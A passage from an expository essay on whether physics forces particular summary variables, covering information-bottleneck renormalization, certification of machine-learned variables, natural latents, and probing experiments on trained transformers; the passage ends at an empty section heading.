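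where $\bar r_h$ is the average of $r_v$ over the blocks that receive the value $h$. An encoder that assigns $h$ at random always satisfies this equation, because every $\bar r_h$ is then zero. An informative encoder becomes the better choice once $\beta\varepsilon^2$ exceeds 1, so the threshold is $1/\beta = \varepsilon^2$.

At the critical point, the eigenvalues of a wide cylinder are related to scaling dimensions. Physicists call local quantities such as the spin or the energy operators. An operator has scaling dimension $D$ if its correlation with itself at a distance $r$ falls as $r^{-2D}$. In two dimensions, the corresponding renormalization exponent is $y = 2 - D$, so the most relevant operator has the smallest $D$. For a wide cylinder, $\lambda_1/\lambda_0 = e^{-2\pi D/L}$, where $D$ belongs to the most relevant operator, and the threshold becomes

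$$\frac{1}{\beta} = e^{-4\pi D B/L}.$$

In the Ising model, the most relevant operator is the magnetization, with $D = 1/8$. If the buffer is as long as the cylinder's circumference, $1/\beta = e^{-\pi/2}$, so $\beta$ is about 4.8. For the energy, $D = 1$ and $1/\beta = e^{-4\pi}$, so $\beta$ is about 290,000. Recording a bit about the magnetization therefore gives far more information about the environment than a bit about the energy, so the encoder tracks the magnetization first. The derivation assumes a buffer much longer than the circumference, which makes the difference even greater.

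Gordon and colleagues tested their theory on a critical Ising model three sites around, with a two-row block and a nine-row buffer. They calculated the probability of every arrangement and solved the bottleneck equations numerically while varying $\beta$. The encoder first became informative at a $\beta$ between 146.340 and 146.350, consistent with the predicted value of 146.345. Above the threshold, it set the new spin according to the magnetization of the edge row, as predicted.

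This prediction used the exact eigenvalues of the small cylinder. The formula for wide cylinders would give a $\beta$ of about 111, but it is inaccurate for a cylinder only three sites around. The experiment therefore confirms the relation between the encoder and the transfer matrix very precisely, but the further relation to scaling dimensions depends on earlier results about wide cylinders.

For a long buffer, the system determines the number $r_v$, so the investigator has no blocking rule left to choose. However, the derivation assumes that one operator is more relevant than all the others. If two are equally relevant, the investigator still has a choice between them, as with two slow variables that have the same relaxation time.

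Limiting the number of values $h$ can take may also leave more than one best rule. Gordon and colleagues give an example with four block states arranged in a circle. The environment is equally likely to match the block's state, be one step ahead, or be two steps ahead. If $h$ can take only two values, the best rule singles out one state and groups the other three together. This retains 0.12 bits about the environment, compared with 0.08 for any division into pairs. But the four states are equivalent, so singling out any one of them works equally well. Allowing $h$ to take four values removes the ambiguity.

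### Predicting something else

The investigator must decide what a summary should predict before the method can determine the summary. Koch-Janusz and Ringel chose the distant environment. Nothing about the magnet requires this choice, though it is sensible for a physicist interested in large-scale behaviour and matches the "far away" in Wentworth's first claim.

Suppose we want to predict only the energy of a distant region of the Ising magnet at its critical point. Flipping every spin leaves that energy unchanged, so the sign of the block's magnetization doesn't help predict it. The best encoder for a long buffer then tracks the block's energy, which is a different summary from before even though the magnet and the buffer are the same.

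Kline and Palmer (2021), in *Gaussian Information Bottleneck and the Non-Perturbative Renormalization Group*, analysed this dependence for systems whose variables all follow bell curves, where the bottleneck equations have exact solutions. In their main example, the system is a fluctuating field made up of waves, and the target is a random outside force acting on it. The best summary includes waves of wavenumber $q$ once $\beta$ exceeds

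$$\beta(q) = 1 + \frac{t + q^2}{\eta(q)},$$

where $t$ controls how far correlations in the field extend and $\eta(q)$ is the variance of the force at that wavenumber. If the force is equally strong at every wavelength, long waves have the lowest threshold and enter the summary first, as they do in ordinary renormalization. If $\eta(q)$ is proportional to $(t+q^2)^2$, however, the order reverses and short waves enter first. Kline and Palmer acknowledge that this reversed case is badly behaved for a truly continuous field. In another example, the best variables are not waves at all and have no obvious physical interpretation.

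The target can also be the system's own future. Kline and Palmer point out that the best variables are then the ones that vary most slowly, provided the system's statistics don't change over time. In that case, the bottleneck selects the slow variables that a timescale gap reveals. If the target is an outside signal that drives the system, the best variables may not be the slowest ones.

The target is the quantity to predict, which the definition of "forced" already requires the investigator to state. The bottleneck method is therefore a way to find the summary that the physics forces once the inputs are given. The investigator also chooses the shape of the block and the width of the buffer.

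Some systems have more than one set of large-scale variables. Kline and Palmer (2023), in *Multi-Relevance*, built a model with a hidden two-position switch, and each position has its own set. Each position contributes two relevant parameters, making four in total. When the two positions produce overlapping patterns, a standard renormalization calculation that ranks all the variables on one scale finds only three. Principal component analysis, which ranks combinations of variables by how much they vary, can oversimplify in the same way because it mixes the two sets. Kline and Palmer had networks of neurons in mind, where the important combinations of cells may depend on what the network is responding to.

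### Certifying a learned variable

A learned variable can predict well for the wrong reason. In a well-known example, an image classifier used snow in the background to distinguish wolves from huskies, so it would mistake a husky in snow for a wolf. In *Certifying Learned Variables*, the philosopher Freeborn (2026) asks when a variable found by machine learning counts as part of a system's physics and not just a useful stand-in like the snow.

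He calls a variable effective if its relationship to the behaviour it is supposed to govern holds under every change that the relevant physical theory treats as irrelevant, and a proxy if some such change breaks the relationship. Certifying a variable means having good grounds to believe it is effective. The theory must identify the irrelevant changes independently of the variable's successes, because otherwise one could excuse any failure by calling the change that caused it relevant.

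Freeborn argues that the learned rule for the Ising magnet can be certified, for three reasons taken together:

- Renormalization specifies the irrelevant changes, such as a different grid shape or weak couplings between more distant spins.
- Gordon and colleagues' result explains why a search for information about distant regions should find the variables that matter at large scales.
- The method gives correct answers where physicists already know them. Besides the Ising exponent, he cites a result for the dimer model from *Statistical physics through the lens of real-space mutual information* (2021), which presents a later version of the algorithm. It estimated a scaling dimension of 1.00037, where theory gives 1.

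None of these reasons depends on recognising the learned rule as the majority rule, so researchers can certify a variable before anyone knows what it represents. The weakest part of the argument is the link between Gordon and colleagues' result and the actual program. They derived the result for a perfect encoder with a long buffer, whereas Koch-Janusz and Ringel trained an approximate encoder on a window only three times as wide as the block. Freeborn accepts that a theorem about an ideal method doesn't automatically apply to a trained network, which is partly why he wants the comparison with known results.

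Certification also doesn't make a variable unique. Freeborn says it applies most directly to the role a variable plays, and different variables can play the same role. So two blocking rules could both be certified even if they assign different spins to the same block.

His other example is softness, the machine-learned predictor of which particles in a glass will move next. Researchers described each particle by the distances and angles between its neighbours, then trained a classifier to separate particles that were about to rearrange from those that stayed put. Softness is the classifier's score, a weighted sum of these measurements. In simulations, about 90 per cent of the particles on the verge of rearranging had positive softness. The probability that a particle of softness $S$ rearranges at temperature $T$ also follows

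$$P(\text{rearrange}\,|\,S) \propto \exp\!\left(\Sigma(S) - \frac{\Delta E(S)}{T}\right),$$

where $\Delta E$ acts as an energy barrier that varies roughly in a straight line with $S$, and $\Sigma$ is a contribution from entropy.

Freeborn concludes that softness can't yet be certified, despite this success. Researchers can calculate it but haven't identified the physical property it measures. Theories of glass also differ on whether local structure controls the motion at all. No accepted theory therefore specifies which changes in material, density or preparation should leave the formula intact. Testing softness on more glasses wouldn't settle this by itself, because a failure might mean either that softness is a proxy or that the new glass lies outside the range where the formula should hold.

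Inferring the barrier from data can also give the wrong value. Freeborn cites a 2024 study by Arabind Swain, Sean Ridout and Ilya Nemenman, who applied the softness method to a model whose true barrier they knew. With realistic amounts of data, the method predicted rearrangements accurately but consistently underestimated the barrier. The formula appeared to fit at every temperature, so the fit would not have revealed the error.

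Freeborn doesn't conclude that softness is a proxy, because nobody has shown that an irrelevant change breaks its relationship to rearrangement. He thinks softness could be certified if a theory of glass correctly predicted in advance which changes preserve that relationship. For example, a theory might predict that changing the density alters how many particles have each softness but not the form of the rearrangement formula. Researchers have begun to build such a theory by treating each particle as trapped behind a barrier set by its softness, but they are still working out where it applies and which other variables it needs.

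## Moving from a forced summary to what agents must learn

Suppose a summary has passed every test so far. The results describe a physical system and a question about it. To conclude that an agent will learn the summary, one has to add premises about the agent:

1. It wants to predict or control something that the summary helps with, over a similar stretch of time and to a similar accuracy.
2. Its sensors pick up enough to work out the summary's value.
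3. It has enough memory for the summary but too little to store everything.
4. Its way of learning can find the summary in a reasonable time.
5. It stores the summary in a form that other agents could recognise.

An argument may not need all five, because "the agent has the summary" can mean three things. The first is that the summary's value could in principle be worked out from what the agent stores. The second is that the agent needs the summary, and would predict or act less well without it. The third is that the agent represents the summary, so that part of its internal state carries the value in a form the rest of the agent uses. A hard disk that holds the velocity of every molecule in a gas determines the temperature, but the disk does not need the temperature or store it separately. The strongest theorems concern the first meaning, but the hope of finding human concepts inside a machine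 depends on the third.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a probabilistic model of the same two observables, $X_1$ and $X_2$, such as the exact states of two well-separated chunks of a gas. Each model also contains a latent variable, which the agent doesn't observe but uses to explain how the observables are related. Alice's latent might be temperature, and Bob's might be something she has never heard of. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that Bob's latent determines hers, whatever his turns out to be.

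The answer uses two conditions. A latent satisfies mediation if $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent of each other once one knows the latent. It satisfies redundancy if each observable alone is enough to determine it. A natural latent satisfies both. In a gas at equilibrium, temperature comes close. One can measure it in either chunk, and once one knows it, the detailed state of one chunk gives practically no further information about the other. (Strictly, one has to round the temperature, because a chunk of $10^{12}$ molecules only fixes it to about one part in a million.)

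Either condition is easy to satisfy alone. The complete state of the first chunk is a mediator, because someone who already knows it can learn nothing more about the second chunk by looking at the first. A constant is redundant, because one can determine its value from any chunk. It is harder to find a variable that contains enough information to mediate but little enough to be redundant.

Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. Intuitively, the observables $X_1$ and $X_2$ can share information only through the mediator. Both contain the redundant variable, so the mediator must contain it too.

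A short calculation shows this and also allows for errors. Write $H(A\,|\,B)$ for the average number of bits of uncertainty about $A$ that remain once one knows $B$. Let $R$ be a function of $X_1$ that one can nearly recover from $X_2$, with $\varepsilon$ bits of uncertainty remaining, and let $M$ be an exact mediator. Once one knows $M$, seeing $X_2$ gives no further information about $X_1$, and so none about $R$. Therefore

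$$H(R\,|\,M) = H(R\,|\,M, X_2) \le H(R\,|\,X_2) = \varepsilon.$$

If $M$ leaves $\delta$ bits of mutual information between $X_1$ and $X_2$, the bound becomes $\varepsilon + \delta$. If both observables leave some uncertainty about $R$, up to $\varepsilon$ bits each, Wentworth and Lorell's bound is $2\varepsilon + \delta$.

The worked example is a coin whose bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Someone flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same again. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The majority result of the first batch is nearly redundant, since the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it, nearly all from coins that are close to fair. By the general bound, the bias must determine the majority result to within 0.12 bits. The reverse doesn't hold, because a coin that gave 900 heads in the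 first batch will probably give about 900 in the second, and knowing only that heads won doesn't capture this. The majority result is therefore redundant but not natural.

If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, so by the theorem Bob's latent determines hers as long as his is a mediator. If Bob's latent is also natural, each determines the other, so they are relabellings of the same variable. Natural latents are therefore unique up to relabelling, as a forced summary must be.

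Wentworth and Lorell also prove that no weaker condition guarantees translation. Bob can choose either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his latent, because each is a mediator. For Alice's guarantee to cover both choices, each observable alone must determine her latent, which is the redundancy condition. So among latents that mediate, Alice can be certain of translating only the natural ones.

The theorem only guarantees a translation from Bob's latent to Alice's. Bob's latent might contain far more than Alice's, and Bob satisfies the theorem equally well if he memorises $X_1$ in full or thinks in terms of temperature.

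### What the theorem takes for granted

The guarantee rests on four assumptions:

- Alice and Bb assign the same probabilities to every combination of values of $X_1$ and $X_2$, though they may disagree about everything else.
- They divide what they observe into $X_1$ and $X_2$ in the same way.
- Bob's latent accounts for all the dependence between the two, at least approximately.
- A natural latent exists.

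In a gas, chaos makes agents' predictions agree. Agents whose instruments differ enormously in precision will give nearly the same probabilities for what each chunk will be doing after enough collisions. Their predictions for the next few collisions will differ, because the agent with the best instruments can forecast details that the others can't. The theorem doesn't cover these short-term predictions.

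The assumption about Bob's latent is stronger than it looks. If Bob isn't interested in how the two chunks are related, his model may not contain a mediator, and Alice then has no guarantee.

If a latent is exactly redundant, some function of $X_1$ always equals some function of $X_2$, which is a deterministic constraint between them. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact natural latent exists only if the observables are independent given the value of such a constraint. Most related quantities fail this test. For example, people's heights and weights are related, but no function of height equals a function of weight, apart from constants. Wentworth and Lorell accept that even an approximate natural latent doesn't always exist, and they expect the interesting cases to be approximate.

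### The four-state chain, now and later

One of their examples connects the theorem to the physics. If a Markov chain has a timescale gap, its state over some interval splits into a part that almost certainly stays the same and a part that gets thoroughly mixed. The conserved part should then be an approximate natural latent between the states at the start and end of the interval. *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, a less technical introduction, divides the state of a gas in the same way, with average energy as the natural latent between states at different times.

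We can quantify this with the four-state chain, which swaps within a pair with probability 0.49 and crosses between pairs with probability 0.01. Let $X_1$ be the state now and $X_2$ the state $n$ steps later, and suppose that all four states are equally likely. The candidate latent is the present low-or-high label, which $X_1$ determines exactly. $X_2$ gives the correct label only if the chain is then in the pair where it started, which has probability $(1 + 0.98^n)/2$.

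| Steps later | Uncertainty about the present label, given the later state (bits) | Dependence between the two states, given the present label (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.0000015 |
| 12 | 0.49 | Practically 0 |
| 20 | 0.65 | Practically 0 |
| 200 | 0.9998 | Practically 0 |

The middle column measures failures of redundancy, and the right column failures of mediation. After one step, mediation is slightly imperfect because every crossing is between 1 and 3 or between 2 and 4, so someone who sees that the chain has crossed can tell exactly which state it came from. By the second step, swaps within the pairs have destroyed nearly all of that information.

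The timescale gap therefore provides mediation, because once the fast variable no longer depends on its past, only the slow label connects the present to the future. Redundancy weakens as the time window grows, because the label slowly changes. At two steps, any exact mediator must determine the present label to within 0.14 bits. At 20 steps, the bound loosens to 0.65 bits, compared with one bit of uncertainty for someone with no information about the label.

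The other candidates do much worse at two steps. The odd-or-even label leaves 0.86 bits of dependence between the states, and the later state gives practically no information about the label. A constant is perfectly redundant but leaves the same 0.86 bits. The full present state mediates perfectly, but the later state leaves 1.14 bits of uncertainty about it.

Setting both probabilities to 0.25 removes the gap. After two steps, the later state leaves 0.95 bits of uncertainty about each of the low-or-high and odd-or-even labels, so both are far from redundant. Neither label mediates well either, because each accounts for only about half of the 0.094 bits of information that the present and later states share. A constant is now closer to being a natural latent than either label, because it is perfectly redundant and leaves only those 0.094 bits unexplained.

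The original chain reaches the same condition after enough steps. After 200 steps, a constant is an excellent natural latent because the two states are almost independent. At an intermediate time such as 12 steps, the label is uncertain by 0.49 bits and a constant leaves 0.51 bits unaccounted for, so no candidate on the list comes close to qualifying.

### Forced summaries that are not natural latents

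The low-or-high label is a poor natural latent at 20 steps, but it is still the best summary for forecasting the state at that time. This difference arises because Wentworth and Lorell let Bob take his latent from anywhere, including the later state, which a forecaster can't use. If Bob has to forecast from the present state alone, his latent must be a function of that state. Shalizi and Moore's argument about causal states then applies: any function that loses no predictive information must determine the coarsest function that loses none. Bob's latent will therefore determine the label, apart from a negligible error, and this result doesn't depend on redundancy.

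Agents who forecast the same thing from the same observations may therefore share more than the theorem guarantees, while agents in different places may share less. In Gordon and colleagues' critical magnet, the best summary of a block and the best summary of a distant region depend on different rows of spins. Each summary mediates between the two regions, but when the buffer between them is long, the summaries are only weakly correlated, so neither determines the other. An agent that could see only the block and one that could see only the distant region would each have a forced summary, but they couldn't translate between them.

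Two chunks of gas at equilibrium don't have this problem, because both have the same temperature. But physics can force a summary on each observer without forcing the same summary on all of them.

### Finite distances and the choice of parts

Before the 2025 theorem, most of the mathematics concerned infinite distances. Wentworth's "telephone theorem" applies to a sequence of variables in which each depends only on the one before, like people passing a message down a line. In the limit, information about the first variable either survives perfectly or disappears. In *Natural Abstractions*, a long review of the theory, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) object that most useful abstractions don't survive that limit. For example, the speed of a rotating gear matters to someone a few feet away, but information about it is lost in noise by the time it reaches another galaxy.

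Wentworth agreed that finite distances were the right target, and the error bounds in the 2025 theorem apply to them. But the bounds don't settle whether levels of abstraction are clearly separate or shade into one another, which Chan and colleagues also asked. That depends on each system's relaxation times. In the four-state chain, a constant gradually replaces the label over dozens of steps. Simon's insulated building has more clearly separate levels because there are several wide gaps between its relaxation times. In some systems, such as glasses, the levels aren't distinct.

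Their objection about the choice of parts is harder to meet. Suppose two particles on a line are either both near $+1$ or both near $-1$, with a little independent noise. Each particle's position shows which side they are on, so the side is a natural latent. But physicists also routinely describe such a pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. If the noise is Gaussian and equally strong for both particles, these two numbers are independent, and the only natural latent is a constant.

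The same trick works on the chain. One could record the current label and whether the later label differs from it, instead of recording both labels. This pair contains the same information, but its two parts are independent, so there is no shared information for a latent to capture.

Wentworth replied that there is a strongly preferred way to divide up the universe, because physical influences are local. It makes little sense to use variables that mix the states of five widely separated patches of space, and an agent's senses won't provide them in that form. One reviewer answered that a centre of mass mixes distant particles and is still a reasonable variable. I think locality does help, most of all with divisions in time.

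 Any agent that acts on forecasts has to separate what it knows now from what it will find out later, whatever coordinates it prefers.

Chan and colleagues also list claims that the theorems don't support, including the claim that natural abstractions are low-dimensional. Wentworth had described this as "basically proven", but he conceded in his reply that he had been overexcited. Intuitions from physics had led him to assume that deterministic constraints must be few. An integrable gas is a counterexample, because it has about as many conserved quantities as particles.

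The claim that the available concepts are discrete is also unsupported. One agent might track a gear's rotation speed and another its temperature, but a third could track any weighted sum of the two, and the weights can vary smoothly. A natural latent contains all the shared information but doesn't determine how to divide it into separate concepts.

### Goals that need different summaries

Translation doesn't require Bob to care about Alice's variable, but whether he would keep it depends on his goals. *Convergent Preferences Over Information Structures*, a 2023 LessWrong post, examines when agents with different goals would choose to keep the same information. In its simplest setting, an agent observes the state of its environment, keeps one of a limited number of signals, and acts on that signal alone. Choosing which states share a signal amounts to choosing macrostates.

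In this setting, every grouping of the states is the best one for some goal. One such goal assigns each group its own action and rewards the agent only when its action matches the group that the state belongs to. For example, an agent rewarded for correctly naming the state as odd or even has no use for the low-or-high label, however slowly that label changes.

A theorem by the statistician David Blackwell shows that one summary is at least as good as another for every goal only if the second can be computed from the first, perhaps with some added noise. For groupings, this means that the first must subdivide the second. If two different groupings have the same number of groups, neither can subdivide the other, so each is better than the other for some goal.

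Goals agree more when every agent has to work through the same world. One of the post's examples amounts to a machine with two independent dials, one with four positions and one with five. Each action is a key that fits one position of one dial and delivers some outcome when the dial is there. Keys for the four-position dial fail 1 per cent of the time. An agent that can keep only four signals should record the four-position dial, which lets it succeed 99 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for the other dial. An agent with five signals should record the five-position dial and succeed every time.

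This holds whichever outcome the agent wants, so all agents with the same memory agree on the summary. But the two dials are unrelated. One extra signal replaces the shared summary with one that has no connection to it, which is a problem for anyone hoping that a more capable agent will keep the concepts of a less capable one. The post offers a possible solution, which it credits to Wentworth. People can reason about what a tree's DNA explains without knowing the sequence, so an agent may be able to refer to a summary too large for it to store.

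The examples are artificial, and the post doesn't claim that real environments behave like the two dials. There is also a general reason to expect different goals to require some of the same information. In an example from Chan and colleagues, a cat is chasing a mouse. Tiny movements in the cat's fur are of no use to the mouse, because noise erases such details before they can affect it. The mouse does need the cat's position and direction, and so would animals with many other goals. Similarly, in the four-state chain, only the low-or-high label helps with forecasts more than a few steps ahead, so every goal that depends on such forecasts requires it.

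Wentworth and Lorell suggest, but do not prove, a similar link between natural latents and what agents need to learn. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, so a system that has to pass its predictions through a narrow channel should tend to use one. An agent with one bit of memory, forecasting the original chain two steps ahead, does best to store the low-or-high label, which retains nearly all of the 0.86 bits available. When both probabilities are 0.25, the low-or-high and odd-or-even labels retain 0.046 bits each, so two agents could store different labels and do equally well.

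### Sensors

In the LessWrong post's setting, imperfect perception removes every summary that the agent couldn't compute from what it perceives. For example, if an agent in the four-state chain sees only whether the state is odd or even, no record of its readings, however long, will tell it whether the state is low or high, because swapping the low pair of states with the high pair would leave the probabilities of the readings unchanged.

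Redundancy makes this less of a problem. An agent can measure the temperature of a gas at equilibrium from almost any part of the gas and with many kinds of instrument, so agents with very different senses can all measure it. A variable that shows up in only one place, or only to one kind of sensor, is much easier to miss.

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) gives such differences a larger role. It compares shared concepts to the similar shapes that sharks and dolphins evolved separately because both needed to swim fast. Squid also hunt in the sea but look different because they have no spine. Likewise, agents should share concepts when they have similar senses, live at a similar scale and face similar pressures, and an agent that relies on sonar or smell may form different concepts from one that relies on sight. On this view, natural latents are one of several sources of agreement.

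A reader replied that the most important pressures on practically every learner are to predict well and to use few resources, so agents with different senses should still share many concepts. The reader added that if agents needed much more than these two pressures to reach the same concepts, the hypothesis would be too weak to be interesting. The natural latents theorem can't settle this dispute over how far shared concepts extend, because it assumes two agents who already agree on their predictions.

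### How much the gas depends on the observer

In *The Plan*, his yearly account of his research, Wentworth (2025) argues that these differences between agents hardly matter for a gas. He argues that chaos wipes out everything except the conserved quantities, and he calls this account "territory-first" because it explains the summary by the properties of the gas, with little reference to minds.

One could object that coarse-graining depends on the observer even in thermodynamics. The entropy of an isolated gas never changes if we calculate it from the exact probability distribution over microstates. It rises only if we ignore some details, and its value depends on which details we choose to ignore. Its rise towards the future also depends on an assumption about the early universe. Temperature also has no single microscopic meaning. In a dilute gas it measures the molecules' average kinetic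 energy, but thermal radiation also has a temperature and contains no molecules.

These points show that nobody can derive thermodynamics from the laws of mechanics alone, but they are a weaker objection to Wentworth's claim about the gas. Collisions conserve energy however we group the microstates, so the grouping changes the entropy but not which quantities survive. The assumption about the early universe concerns the world, not the observer, so it is the same for all agents in that universe. A natural latent also does not need a single microscopic meaning. Temperature can be common to two regions of radiation just as it can be common to two chunks of gas.

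The physics determines which quantities last, but the observer matters more in choosing among them, because the ones an agent needs depend on its goals and instruments. In the Gibbs paradox, for example, chaos leaves the amounts of both neon isotopes intact, but an agent with no use for the difference can simply count the total.

### Storing a summary in a usable form

An agent that needs a summary may still store it in a form that others can't recover. Chan and colleagues give the example of a one-way permutation, a rule that scrambles values so that each input has its own output. The rule is easy to apply but practically impossible to reverse. The original value and the scrambled one determine each other, so information theory treats them as equivalent. If temperature is a natural latent, scrambled temperature is one too. The theorem guarantees that Alice's variable is a function of Bob's,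 but computing that function could take her longer than the age of the universe.

Defining "forced" up to a relabelling works for physics, where it shouldn't matter whether someone writes down a temperature or its cube. The definition is weaker for agents, because some relabellings are easy to decode and others are practically impossible. An agent that acts on the temperature must be able to use the value it stores, which makes complete scrambling unlikely, but it could still spread the value across thousands of internal variables in a way that only it can readily use.

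Wentworth accepted the criticism at the time and said that representation had become his main concern. In *The Plan* he still lists it among the open problems. He writes that natural latents explain a good deal about what information has to pass between parts of a system, but much less about how to represent it. They may also identify the variables that belong in a law, such as the pressure and temperature of a gas, without giving the law that relates them. He reports some progress on dividing a summary into separate concepts, such as the individual wires and transistors in an electronic circuit, by looking for components that are natural latents over different parts of the system.

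A summary can be compact, useful and fully determined by the physics, and still be out of reach for a particular kind of learner. A reader of *The Plan* pointed out that neural networks learn by small steps, each of which has to improve their performance a little. If a solution has 1,000 parts and is useless until all of them are in place, small steps give no guidance, and the network has to find it by chance. The reader's example is a task in which the answer depends on whether a hidden subset of the inputs contains an odd or even number of 1s. The rule is very short, but finding it by small steps can take exponentially many of them.

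As Chan and colleagues noted in 2023, no theorem showed that selection or training leads a wide range of agents to the same abstractions. Wentworth guessed that the agents that converge would be "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures", which covers brains and neural networks but is far from precise. *The Plan* also proposes what he calls a "mind-first" approach. Researchers would train networks of several designs on data from real physical systems, look for recurring structures inside them, and use those structures to work out which abstractions the world contains.

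## Checking the prediction in trained neural networks

If physics forces a summary and capable learners find such summaries, the summary should turn up inside trained neural networks. Researchers can look for it by training a network on a system they understand completely and recording its internal activity. A fair experiment has three requirements:

- The researchers know the system's forced variables independently of the network. Otherwise they have nothing to check the network's variables against.
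- The learners differ in architecture, training data and goal. If ten copies of one design learn the same variables from the same data, the design or the data might be the reason.
- The comparison ignores relabelling, since one network might store a temperature and another its cube.

The last requirement is hard to meet without crediting the network with variables it doesn't use. Researchers usually look for a variable with a probe, a small model trained to predict the variable from the network's activity. A linear probe uses only weighted sums, so it can miss a variable that the network stores in a nonlinear form. A very flexible probe could calculate a variable from other information in the network, even if the network never uses that variable.

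### Hidden Markov models

A hidden Markov model is a Markov chain whose state the observer can't see. At each step it emits a symbol, with probabilities that depend on the hidden state. Suppose a lamp reports whether the four-state chain is low or high, and is right nine times out of ten. An observer who started with no information should be 90 per cent sure that the chain is low after one report of "low", and 98.7 per cent sure after a second. These probabilities are the observer's belief state, and they contain everything in the past reports that helps to forecast later ones. Researchers can calculate belief states exactly, so they know what a perfect predictor would need to keep.

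*Transformers Represent Causal Abstractions*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, describes an experiment on a hidden Markov model with an adjustable amount of large-scale structure. (The four-state chain could be adjusted similarly by raising its crossing probability until the slow pairs disappear.) The researchers trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on the emitted symbols, then tracked its residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. As they varied the structure, the network's internal representations changed systematically.

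This design meets the requirement for a known system well, and reducing the structure provides a useful control. But it tests one kind of learner with one goal, so it can't show that different learners converge. A representation can also change with the structure without containing the forced variable in a form the network uses. The researchers call the evidence preliminary.

Earlier work had looked for the belief states themselves. With three hidden states, every belief is a point in a triangle, and a long run of symbols produces a pattern of points. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) reported such patterns inside trained transformers. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) found evidence that the architecture affects these patterns. A transformer processes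 many symbols in parallel, so it carries out only part of the ideal updating, in a form that fits its architecture.

An untrained network can pass some of these tests too, so a probe's success means little until someone has tried the same probe on an untrained network. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) presents a benchmark with six families of hidden Markov models and three training runs for each. When the symbols made the hidden state easy to infer, a transformer with random weights showed nearly the same pattern of transitions between states as a trained one. Similarly, if the lamp were right 999 times out of 1,000, its latest report would almost reveal the label, and any network that preserved that report would satisfy a probe. When the symbols revealed little about the hidden state, the trained network lost its advantage, and changing its supposed internal states no longer had selective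 effects.

### Planets and board games

A planet's orbit is a good test because physicists have known the right variables for centuries. The masses, relative positions and relative velocities of a planet and its sun determine their future motion, so these variables are closed. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. The network was given each planet's coordinates at regular intervals and trained to predict the next ones. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the coordinates ($R^2 > 0.9999$).

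To find out which variables the network relied on, Vafa and colleagues used what they call an inductive bias probe. They made 100 small datasets in which the answer depended only on the Newtonian state, trained a copy of the network a little further on each, and studied how the copies extrapolated. A network that organises its data by Newtonian state should give similar answers for similar states. This network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

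They also trained the network further to predict the strength of gravity, then searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, all wrong. Three of them didn't involve distance at all, including

$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1)),$$

where $m_1$ is one of the two masses. A comparison model that received the true state recovered Newton's inverse-square law every time.

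A planet's mass hardly affects its own orbit, so a network might not be able to infer the mass from the orbit alone. Vafa and colleagues therefore included two force readings from each test system in the extra training data. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, where each body visibly moves the other, and the resulting formula was still wrong.

Vafa and colleagues then compared five architectures on two simpler problems: a walk along a line of five positions and the board game Othello. In both, the network received only a list of moves and had to predict the next one. The inductive bias probe here depends only on which inputs share a state, so relabelling the states does not affect it. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than an uninformative model.

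| Architecture | Line: treats same states alike | Line: tells different states apart | Othello: treats same states alike | Othello: tells different states apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Every network's top prediction on the line was a legal move. On Othello, about 90 per cent of top predictions were legal, but learning the game didn't improve the transformer's scores. A transformer that started from random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84.

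The networks tended to group positions that allow the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained one to reconstruct the Othello board, it often produced a wrong board with the right set of legal moves. This coarse-graining suits a learner whose task is to predict the next move. If the quantity to predict is the set of legal moves over a single turn, the dynamics force a summary coarser than the board.

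Predicting the rest of the game requires the board, but a transformer can reread the whole list of moves at every turn, so it doesn't have to carry the board forward. The other four architectures can't reread the list, and they probably hold more information about the board than the extra training revealed. If so, the information was present but not in a form that new tasks could easily use. All five also had the same goal and data, so their shared grouping isn't evidence that learners with other goals would adopt it.

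### Newton's variables or Kepler's

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that Vafa's transformer failed on orbits partly because of how Vafa and colleagues encoded the coordinates. They had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin an unrelated random code, so the network had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours. It learned this imperfectly, and a linear probe recovered the true coordinates from the codes with an $R^2$ of only 0.86.

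Liu and colleagues gave their own transformers continuous coordinates and added noise during training to stop small errors from building up. They then varied how many past positions the network could see. With only two, a linear probe recovered the gravitational force with an $R^2$ of about 0.999 and the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit with an $R^2$ of about 0.9. With 100 positions the results reversed, to about 0.9 for the force and 0.998 for the ellipse. Liu and colleagues call the first network Newtonian and the second Keplerian, after Kepler, who described orbits as ellipses before Newton explained them.

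Around a given sun, the two learners' variables are different descriptions of the same physics, and each set can be calculated from the other. A planet's position and velocity determine its ellipse, and the ellipse, the planet's place on it and its direction of travel determine the velocity. The force also depends only on the planet's present position in these simulations, and every network received that position as an input. The linear probe therefore measured how directly each network represented the information, and a nonlinear probe might have found both sets of variables in both networks.

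The result still matters for anyone who hopes to read a network's concepts, because a small change in design altered which variables were easy to find. It also shows the effect of noisy instruments. Two exact positions a short time apart are enough to determine an orbit around a known sun, but if the positions are noisy, older ones help average out the errors. The networks that saw more of the past predicted better.

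### Do repeated runs find the same variables?

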